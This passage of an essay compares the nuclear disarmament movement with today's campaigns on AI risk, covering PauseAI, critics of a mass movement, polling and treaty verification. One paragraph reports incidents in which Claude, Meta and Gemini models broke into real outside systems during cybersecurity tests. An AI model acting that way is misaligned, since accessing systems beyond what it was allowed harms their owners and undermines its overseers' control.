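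According to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, Reagan's officials made disarmament proposals to undercut the campaigners' appeal in Europe and America, and were startled when the Soviet government accepted them. One result was the 1987 treaty that removed the new missiles from Europe. Eisenhower and Kennedy had also made offers in order to look reasonable. On this account, the movement prompted the proposals, and a change of leader in Moscow turned them into agreements. The world's stock of warheads has since fallen from more than 70,000 to about 12,000, but much of that reduction came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

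The campaign's narrower successes are easier to trace. Opponents of the MX, a new long-range missile, helped to defeat a plan to move it around the deserts of Utah and Nevada, and Congress cut the force from 200 missiles to 50. After the House vote, activists returned to the 1950s demand for a complete test ban, this time as a step towards a freeze. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on his own in August 1985, and Reagan refused to follow. In 1992 Congress cut off money for American tests, and that September the United States held its last. The Cold War was over by then and the tests had lost much of their purpose, but campaigners had kept the proposal under discussion until it became easy to accept.

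### What campaigners take from this now

Wittner's main advice is to agree on one goal. In his 2009 article he argues that the goals of halting nuclear testing and, later, the Freeze let dozens of organisations pool their strength. He suggests a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons as the next goal, with smaller steps along the way. Campaigners in many countries won such a treaty in 2017, and more than 90 governments have signed it, but none of them has nuclear weapons. A common goal seems to work better when the nuclear powers might conceivably accept it, as with the test ban and the Freeze. Even then, the coalition may dissolve once governments grant part of the goal, as happened after the 1963 test ban treaty.

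Meyer focuses more on the periods between waves. Campaigners cannot create the disputes among experts that set off a wave, so he advises them to keep their organisations alive, act quickly when an opportunity comes and claim credit for modest gains. He also warns against copying old tactics, because a petition signed by Nobel laureates had more influence in the early 1960s than it would now, and in today's polarised Congress a campaign that wins over one party is likely to lose the other.

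Cortright and others have revived the Freeze proposal almost word for word. In their "Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race", they ask the nuclear powers for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to developing and deploying more weapons. The call appeared at a bad time for the movement. Ploughshares, a foundation that supports arms control work, reports that funding has fallen sharply, important organisations have closed and talented young staff have left. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

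Clarke, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees public support nearing the level of the 1980s, because 72 per cent of Americans in a January 2026 poll thought that removing the limits on the two arsenals would make their country less secure. The 1983 figure was also 72 per cent, but the match is a coincidence. The 1983 question was about a proposal that had been on ballots across the country, while the 2026 question was about a risk that many people may never have considered before the interviewer raised it. As with the test ban in the 1950s, approval is weak evidence of how much the issue matters to people. The Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's yearly estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe, stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, closer than ever, and Meyer doubts that much of the public noticed.

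Clarke and Ploughshares both want to connect nuclear weapons with causes that people already care about, such as the national debt, the environment or racial justice. Earlier attempts to do this had mixed results. After 1965 the West German marches took up Vietnam and a dispute over emergency laws, and they grew. But at Easter 1968, after a gunman had shot the student leader Rudi Dutschke, the marches that still took place turned into protests against a newspaper publisher. SANE took up Vietnam and lost its focus on the bomb altogether. Ploughshares seems aware of this danger, since it proposes joining forces on specific issues at key moments and keeping the movement's expertise in arms control.

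Clarke also suggests starting with communities near test sites, laboratories and weapons plants. Her model is the opposition to data centres, which blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, mostly through local organising. The suburban protests against missile defence in the late 1960s support her suggestion. But people who live near a weapons plant do not always protest. On the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary in 2023, while a hit film about Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, campaigners marched to the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for American warheads. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in the photographs.

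## Which features of the movement do writers on existential risk want to copy?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The phrase came into use long after the campaigns against nuclear tests, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the idea was highly influential in the twentieth century. Because one danger dominated the others, he writes, "it all happened under the banner of nuclear war." On this view, people who now worry about extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) or engineered diseases can learn from an earlier mass movement with the same concern.

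Ord's remark fits some parts of that movement better than others. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned of annihilation, and by 1986 the philosopher Jeff McMahan was writing about what nuclear deterrence meant for future generations. But the mothers who marched for clean milk were mostly afraid for their own children.

Writers on AI also look back at this history to learn whether governments can hold back a powerful technology at all. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies with very broad uses nearly always spread, with nuclear weapons as a possible, heavily qualified exception. Anyone who wants to slow AI down needs to answer his argument.

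Some of these writers have studied the history and reported findings that are inconvenient for their own side. Others use a famous episode to illustrate a proposal they would have made anyway. These proposals may still be good, but the history does little to support them.

### Expert warnings and a new Pugwash

In July 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, and Fadi Chehadé, who used to run the organisation that oversees internet domain names, called for a new Pugwash movement for AI. In *AI’s Pugwash Moment*, published by Project Syndicate, they ask scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. They say the group could build on existing documents, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

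Slaughter and Chehadé use the history of Pugwash as an illustration, and their main evidence that it worked is its 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Their proposal is also quite unlike the original. The early Pugwash meetings were private, and although they covered many subjects, they usually included technical talks on a test ban. The large assembly that Slaughter and Chehadé propose to draft public principles would be more like the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which is not known to have changed any government's policy. The nearest thing to Pugwash in AI is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have agreed on joint statements about catastrophic risks.

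Leo Szilard, who organised the 1945 petition to Truman, had a reputation among people worried about AI for foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and reducing the risk. Katja Grace set out to check this story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, by reading primary and secondary sources and interviewing experts. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked the historian how a patent, which normally makes an invention public, could have helped to contain the bomb.

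MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But his secret 1934 patent neither kept the idea from spreading nor interested the military. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who later helped Russell with his manifesto, refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons released in fission. According to MIRI, that paper led several powers to start bomb programmes. Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons.

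In 1939 Szilard and Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, though MIRI doubts that it caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard and Einstein wanted the United States to build a bomb before Germany did, so their warning was an argument for joining a race. Something similar has happened with AI. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned about superintelligent AI, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

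### International control and cases of restraint

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe draw nine lessons for technologies such as AI from the years 1944 to 1951. They study the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which ended with the failure of the Baruch Plan. The most hopeful lesson is that proposals which would normally sound naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946, for example, the American government adopted, with changes, a plan for a United Nations body that would own and run the world's uranium mines and its reactors for making bomb material.

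Most of the other lessons are less encouraging. Some powerful supporters of the plan wanted only to look reasonable and to blame Moscow when the talks failed. Secrecy let General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, win arguments by implying that he knew more than his opponents. He told officials that the Soviet Union needed about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Secrecy also kept information from military planners. A war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven even at the end of that year.

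Zaidi and Dafoe think that scientists had real power to shape policy if they understood politics, and they advise today's experts to spend time finding allies. J. Robert Oppenheimer had to teach his colleagues how atomic energy worked before they could write the 1946 plan. But the diplomat George Kennan found the scientists as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens", and they had no effective answer when Truman handed the plan to Baruch to change as he liked. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, made his boldest proposal for cooperation with Moscow just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that campaigners look for officials who are about to leave and have less to lose.

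Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the public mattered, because domestic pressure pushed Truman into accepting the principle of international control before his secretary of state had tried to get anything in return. They conclude that public opinion can be shaped, and recommend publicity campaigns. They also find that people could hold views in tension with each other. In October 1945, for example, 17 per cent of Americans supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs. These results are easier to reconcile than Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, because a promise not to use the bomb did not require handing control of it to the United Nations.

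Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about generalizing from a single case. Because a large shock at the right moment might have changed the result, they focus on how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, and put little weight on the plan's failure. They also list many ways in which nuclear weapons differ from AI.

ControlAI, a campaign group, tells the same story with far less caution. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to decades of near misses and blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, omitting the American negotiators' own weak commitment. It also credits the missile talks of the 1970s with slowing the arms race, although both sides went on to deploy thousands more warheads. ControlAI wanted an international AI organisation and used the history mostly to make that proposal vivid. Signore Galilei, in *The failed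 plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), is unsure which lessons matter most but suspects that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology, though he says many need much more study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions radioactive "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons governments built far better than the ones governments abandoned.

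His strongest example is nuclear weapons themselves. He counts roughly 31 to 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have the bomb today, so the share that ended without one lies between

(31 − 9) ÷ 31 ≈ 0.71 and (38 − 9) ÷ 38 ≈ 0.76,

or about three-quarters. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since merely considering a bomb is a low bar and some of these countries relied on American protection instead. Maas accepts that many projects died from cost, infighting or doubts that they would work. In a few cases the reasons do seem to have included fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure. He thinks restraint is harder with AI, partly because companies can profit from it at every stage of development, and he says that the past offers no blueprint.

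### One demand and a movement ready in advance

PauseAI, a volunteer network founded in 2023, comes closest to copying the protest side of the nuclear movement. In 2026 its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleagues published an argument for funding a social movement against catastrophic risk from AI. They start with the example of a politician who believes an expert's warning but does nothing, because no voters have raised the subject and the industry would object. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them she agreed but needed to see more public support.

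PauseAI does not expect to win a treaty by itself. It lists five things that a global pause would need:

- a public mandate that politicians can see;
- agreement among leading experts and officials that a pause is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers;
- a technical plan for carrying out the treaty;
- organisers who can turn a sudden event into political action.

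It leaves the expert consensus and the technical plan mainly to other groups. It argues for building a movement early because organisers who start recruiting after a shock may miss the short period when governments are willing to act.

PauseAI's single demand is a pause in developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding international treaty. Fournes and his colleagues treat the pause as a means and would support a better one if it appeared, but they think a movement needs one clear demand to gather around. Lawrence Wittner gives nuclear campaigners the same advice. PauseAI also insists that it is not asking any country to stop alone. Graham accused the test-ban campaigners of missing this distinction between one-sided and mutual steps, but PauseAI did not take it from him. It was responding to the objection that China would win if the West paused.

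Little of PauseAI's evidence comes from the nuclear movement. Its main historical example is the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. PauseAI concludes that a movement should grow through small local groups and personal contacts as well as publicity.

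The history of the nuclear disarmament movement supports that conclusion. Women Strike for Peace organised its first strike so quickly partly because many of its founders already belonged to SANE. Norman Cousins started assembling his coalition nine months before there was a treaty to defend in the Senate.

The record gives less support to the idea that organisers can make a movement grow on a schedule. The size of the first Aldermaston march surprised its planners. PauseAI's London protest in February 2026 drew about 300 people, which the group calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and Fournes, who was asking for donations, said he was over 80 per cent confident that with ten times the resources it could build a large movement in under two years. David Meyer's work on earlier waves suggests that growth depends heavily on events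 and on disputes among experts, which organisers do not control.

### How much did protest change?

Charlie Harrison's study is the most direct attempt to measure protest as a precedent for AI. He wrote it in reply to Suleyman during a summer research programme on existential risk, and he discloses that he has taken part in several AI protests. Harrison argues that Suleyman is wrong to compare AI with electricity and the printing press. Those came from individual inventors, while a few very rich companies are building advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Printing is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can restrain AI, even if AI proves just as useful.

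Harrison used two sets of criteria to choose his cases. The first covers what drives a technology, namely who develops it and how much scientific, strategic, commercial and public value it has. The second covers why people wanted to restrain it, including whether it seemed to threaten catastrophe and whether there had been a warning shot, a harmful event that shows the public the danger is real. He also wanted cases in which protest might have made a difference. He chose geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially), nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified crops.

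For each event he estimated how much protest had raised its probability, in percentage points:

effect = probability with the protests − probability without them.

| Event | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering test is cancelled | 30–60 points |
| Britain's SPICE geoengineering test is cancelled | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
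| Sweden gives up its nuclear programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards a "nuclear freeze", 1980s | 20–40 |
| Nuclear treaties follow Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Britain adopts stricter climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| International rules on CFCs tighten from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe stops approving new modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

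Harrison says these ranges are his own judgments after two to five hours of reading on each case. He does not show how he got from the history to the numbers, so a reader cannot tell why Sweden's range starts at 1 and Kazakhstan's at 5. Another researcher could easily produce different ranges from the same facts.

The estimates do have some consistency. Suppose protest affected the nuclear treaties only by changing Reagan's approach. The middle of the range is 30 points for Reagan and 10 for the treaties, which implies that his change of approach raised the chance of the treaties by

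10 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 points. That is plausible, since the treaties also needed a willing Soviet leader. As evidence of Reagan's motives, Harrison quotes a private remark to his secretary of state in 1983. If arms control remained an issue, Reagan said, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and "propose eliminating all nuclear weapons." This is better evidence than a speech, though it does not show what Reagan would have wanted without the protests. The label in the table is also too generous, because Reagan never accepted the Freeze. He softened his language and reopened talks.

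Harrison concludes that protest can shape international agreements, but his numbers support this only weakly. His upper estimates of its effect are 15 points for the nuclear treaties and 10 points for the stricter rules on CFCs, the two outcomes that involved new agreements between governments. The largest effects are on decisions within one country or one university. Groups like PauseAI want a treaty, the kind of outcome on which he found protest had the least effect.

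He looked for protests that might have worked, so his list leaves out CND, which was one of the largest movements of its time but did not get Britain to give up its bomb. The cases can therefore show that governments sometimes give up strategically valuable technologies when protesters are among those pressing them, but not how often.

Harrison's nuclear cases also leave out the campaign against nuclear tests from 1954 to 1963. His closest case is Kazakhstan, where a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. The test site closed two years later. Harrison's 5 to 15 points refer only to Kazakhstan's later decision to give up the weapons it had inherited, and protest probably did far more to stop the tests than to bring about that decision.

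The earlier test-ban campaign would have been a useful check on his method. It meets his criteria, since governments valued the tests highly and the public saw them as dangerous, and historians have used archival records to debate its effect for decades. It would also have complicated his conclusions, because the campaign won a treaty that still allowed underground testing.

### Warning shots and allies inside government

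Harrison stresses the importance of warning shots. He thinks the bombing of Japan, the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima and the discovery of the ozone hole were each crucial to the protests that followed. He also found an exception in Europe, where people turned against modified crops in the late 1990s without any disaster involving the crops, after an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

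The same event can affect public opinion very differently in different countries. The Bravo test led to a mass petition in Japan after its fallout hit a Japanese boat and Japanese fish, while most Americans saw the tests as protection against the Soviet Union and still wanted the rest of the series to go ahead. Fear can also fade quickly, as it did in Britain within months of the Cuban missile crisis.

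Harrison also found that successful campaigns against geoengineering and genetically modified crops talked more about injustice than risk. Media coverage, for example, portrayed the Harvard experiment as a conflict between the indigenous Sami people and a rich American university. He could have added the test-ban campaign, in which parents objected that nobody had asked them before strontium-90 got into their children's milk.

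His other main recommendation is to combine inside and outside strategies, so that experts persuade officials privately while campaigners put public pressure on them. In Kazakhstan, American and Soviet specialists persuaded two US senators to fund the removal of nuclear weapons while the local movement was turning the public against the weapons. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, prefers the campaign against the slave trade as an example, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. That campaign's leaders lobbied Parliament and built popular support at the same time. But they took twenty years to get the trade banned and about thirty more to end slavery, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

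The dispute over missile defence is a good nuclear example of the two strategies working together. Advisers who had failed to stop the system by arguing in private did better once they published their objections and suburban residents protested. But the strategies can also hurt each other, as when SANE's purge of communists kept it respectable in Washington but drove away active members.

### The case against a popular movement

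Not everyone in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, wants a movement. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that one would probably do more harm than good. He does not rely on nuclear history, but much of his argument can be tested against it.

Leicht's first worry is that the right policy keeps changing. A movement built around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 system, would be making an unworkable demand today. Experts can switch to a new proposal quickly, but ordinary members tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. Members also need to know whether they are winning, and nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. The test-ban campaigners had less trouble with both problems, because a bomb test was the same kind of event in 1963 as in 1954, and people could count the explosions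 or measure the strontium in milk.

He also expects other causes to take the movement over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big companies, and these issues attract crowds more easily than extinction does. An organiser of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms. The nuclear movement had this problem repeatedly. SANE turned into an anti-war group during the Vietnam War, and communists and socialists fought over the Japanese movement until it split.

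Another risk is that a movement will look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which Leicht credits partly to a belief that opposition to the ban was genuine. If wealthy donors pay to create a movement, he argues, politicians may start to dismiss even spontaneous support. Something like this happened in 1963, when many senators ignored late letters against the test ban treaty because they thought someone had organised the letters.

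Leicht's last objection is that opponents could blame careful researchers for anything a protester does. He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when the public can easily tell them apart. That would be difficult if the same donors fund both. Senator Dodd used a similar kind of guilt by association when he turned one organiser's suspected communism against the whole test-ban movement.

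In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The case fits Leicht's warning, but Transformer draws the opposite conclusion, that angry people are less likely to turn violent if they have an organised way to act.

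Other replies to Leicht are about politics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that the groups that organise will decide what is in them. PauseAI's supporters argue that a public movement is coming anyway, so it should include people who care about extinction. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She also cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht concedes that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

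To guard against being taken over, PauseAI requires its national branches to sign up to common positions and a code of conduct, and its central body can withdraw their right to use the name. SANE's board used a similar power over its New York chapters in 1960, and kept control but lost perhaps half of them.

Leicht recommends many small organisations instead of one broad movement, with each speaking for people who have a definite stake, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. The nuclear movement had groups like this too. Tokyo's fishmongers started collecting signatures because customers had stopped buying fish, and American homeowners fought missile sites because the Pentagon wanted to put them nearby. Both campaigns spread well beyond the people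 who started them, but the fishmongers' campaign soon became a national movement with the quarrels that Leicht wants to avoid.

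## How well does the nuclear case fit artificial intelligence?

Governments built and tested the bomb, but private companies are building advanced AI, so campaigners have different people to put pressure on. The Atomic Energy Commission had no customers, so although Women Strike for Peace could ask families to cancel their milk deliveries, it could not boycott a weapons laboratory. AI companies can lose customers, and Transformer points out that customers, workers, investors and voters all have some influence over them.

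Companies can also fight back in ways the commission could not. Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed $140 million. A company that slows down also loses ground to domestic as well as foreign competitors. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

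### A technology people use

Hydrogen bomb tests gave ordinary people nothing to use, because the benefits were military or, like "clean" bombs, still only promised. AI, by contrast, is already part of daily life. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics that interested them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. The share who had never used it fell from 33 to 27 per cent.

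Using AI has not made people like it more. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, and young adults have grown more negative even as they adopt it.

People's everyday use of AI would be a serious obstacle to a campaign that wanted to take existing tools away. A pause on more powerful systems would let people keep their chatbots, much as the Limited Test Ban Treaty let governments keep their warheads. But a campaign for a pause has to ask many people to wait for benefits they hope to get from future systems. Fifty-seven per cent expect benefits in medical research, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

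### What plays the part of fallout?

Strontium-90 from nuclear tests turned up in milk even far from the test sites. AI has no single harm that is as widespread and as easy to measure.

Data centres are one candidate for AI's equivalent of fallout. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 49 per cent of Americans opposed a new one in their area and 21 per cent supported it. But a data centre mostly bothers its neighbours, so it is more like the missile sites of the late 1960s than fallout. Job losses could affect far more people, and 41 per cent of workers worried about losing work or hours to AI. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

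Data centres and job losses are lesser concerns for campaigners against extinction, just as fallout was a lesser danger than nuclear war. Fear of fallout brought people into the movement against the bomb, and many left once the tests went underground. Governments could respond to anger about AI in the same way, by limiting data centres and helping displaced workers while companies went on developing more powerful systems.

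The nearest thing to a warning shot came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

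Polls show no jump in public concern after the disclosures. In May, before they came out, 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). An Associated Press-NORC poll in September put the figure at 64 per cent, though the drop may mean nothing because the polls came from different pollsters.

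Quinnipiac University asked the same question twice, which allows a better comparison. Its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But someone could be alarmed by the break-ins without expecting any effect on their own daily life. The same poll found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent were concerned about AI causing extinction, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Concern has probably grown, but "threaten" is a looser word than "extinction", and three years is too long a gap to attribute the rise to one summer.

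The break-ins affected a few companies' computers, while the Bravo test made people ill and contaminated fish, a food that much of Japan ate. Even after the break-ins, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents.

### Slowing down alone or together

In March 1955 NORC asked the same people about continuing American tests and about a mutual ban, and half favoured both. No pollster seems to have asked the same people whether the United States should slow AI down alone and whether it should do so by agreement with China.

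The closest questions come from separate polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Quinnipiac's September poll asked about slowing down or pausing. A December 2025 Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China. Three polls from 2026 asked about working with other countries: AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a later Fox News survey, and ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned and which surveyed only Republican voters.

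| Poll | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger? | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
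| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Work with other countries on shared safety standards? | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate regulation with other countries, or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
| ARI, May 2026 | Should President Trump negotiate an AI agreement with China? (Republicans only) | 77% support, 9% oppose |

In the 1950s most Americans wanted their country to keep testing nuclear weapons unless the Russians stopped too, but most now say they want American companies to slow down AI development, without making that conditional on China.

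Support for restricting AI seems to weaken when the question mentions falling behind, but polls differ on how much. In April 2026 a majority of voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In September a Politico poll found the public split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

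International cooperation gets less support in the table than a pause does, the reverse of the 1950s pattern. Wording could explain this. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that China might carry on without restrictions, and it asked about shared standards rather than a halt. The ARI question was more favorable to cooperation. It described Trump forcing China to accept American rules, so Republicans could support it without accepting any limit on their own country. When Fox News simply asked about coordinating with other countries, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

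Distrust of the other side is much the same in both cases. In 2024, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement limiting AI, according to the America's New Majority Project, a partisan group. Minnesotans were about as doubtful of the Russians in 1957.

People also still combine views that campaigners and their opponents treat as opposites. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71 per cent put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. In another question, 69 per cent wanted the government to concentrate on safety reviews instead of helping companies to develop AI quickly. The overlap must be at least

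71 + 69 − 100 = 40 per cent.

So at least four in ten wanted both an advantage over rivals and a government that put safety before speed. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) similarly found that respondents thought American dominance in AI was very important but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee the technology.

A pause also looks much less popular when people are offered a moderate alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21 per cent chose the ban. Campaigners for a pause may quote the first figure, but politicians will probably offer voters the second choice.

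### Do voters care enough?

These polls are better evidence of which side people take than of how much the issue matters to them, because the pollsters raised the subject. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But as many said the same about protecting workers, and respondents could call every goal important. In the 1950s, nuclear testing also looked far more important when interviewers brought it up than when people named issues themselves.

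The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without intending to vote on the subject themselves. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, suggested that AI fears could steer the November midterm elections, citing a survey in which 58 per cent of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey gives no reason to think that these voters would change their vote over it. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, cited by Transformer, found that existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

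Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. Few Americans think either party handles AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders, although 67 per cent disapprove of Trump's record on it. In 1956, voters worried about nuclear weapons could at least support Stevenson, though he lost.

### Counting explosions and watching computers

Other countries could detect a nuclear test by its debris or at least its tremor, but training an AI model produces neither. It runs on thousands of specialised chips, and satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are working on.

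Proposals for an AI treaty therefore concentrate on the chips, which inspectors could count and monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that this could fail if a country hid a facility, or if researchers found methods that need far less computing power, which would make limits on hardware ineffective.

Governments could limit only the largest training runs in known data centres, as the negotiators of 1963 settled for a partial test ban. Such a treaty would be easier to check, but companies could turn to smaller runs and better algorithms, as weapons designers turned to underground tests.

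Cheating could also matter more than it did in 1963. A few secret tests would have improved Soviet warheads without removing the American ability to retaliate, but a secret lead in AI might be decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this danger with a game-theoretic model of the United States and China. In the model, an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

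Suppose inspectors needed four months to discover a hidden project and the other government needed two more to restart its own. The cheat would gain a lead of

4 + 2 = 6 months,

and the agreement would be safe only if six months were too short to be decisive. If the hidden computers were twice as powerful by then, and progress depended only on computing power, those six months would bring the progress that used to take a year. An agreement could therefore become less safe during a pause if both countries went on making chips. A model of this kind depends on its assumptions about payoffs, and nobody knows how long a decisive lead would be. But the inspectors of 1963 did not face this problem at all, since a Soviet test was no harder to answer after five years of a ban than after one.

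### AI politics at the end of 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause development of advanced systems and create a federal AI department, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Since an American law cannot bind China, opponents can attack the bill as one-sided, as Eisenhower attacked Stevenson's proposal. Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

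Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs. The agreement covered communication and set no limits.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Limited Test Ban Treaty also had gaps, but the countries that had carried out most of the tests signed it.

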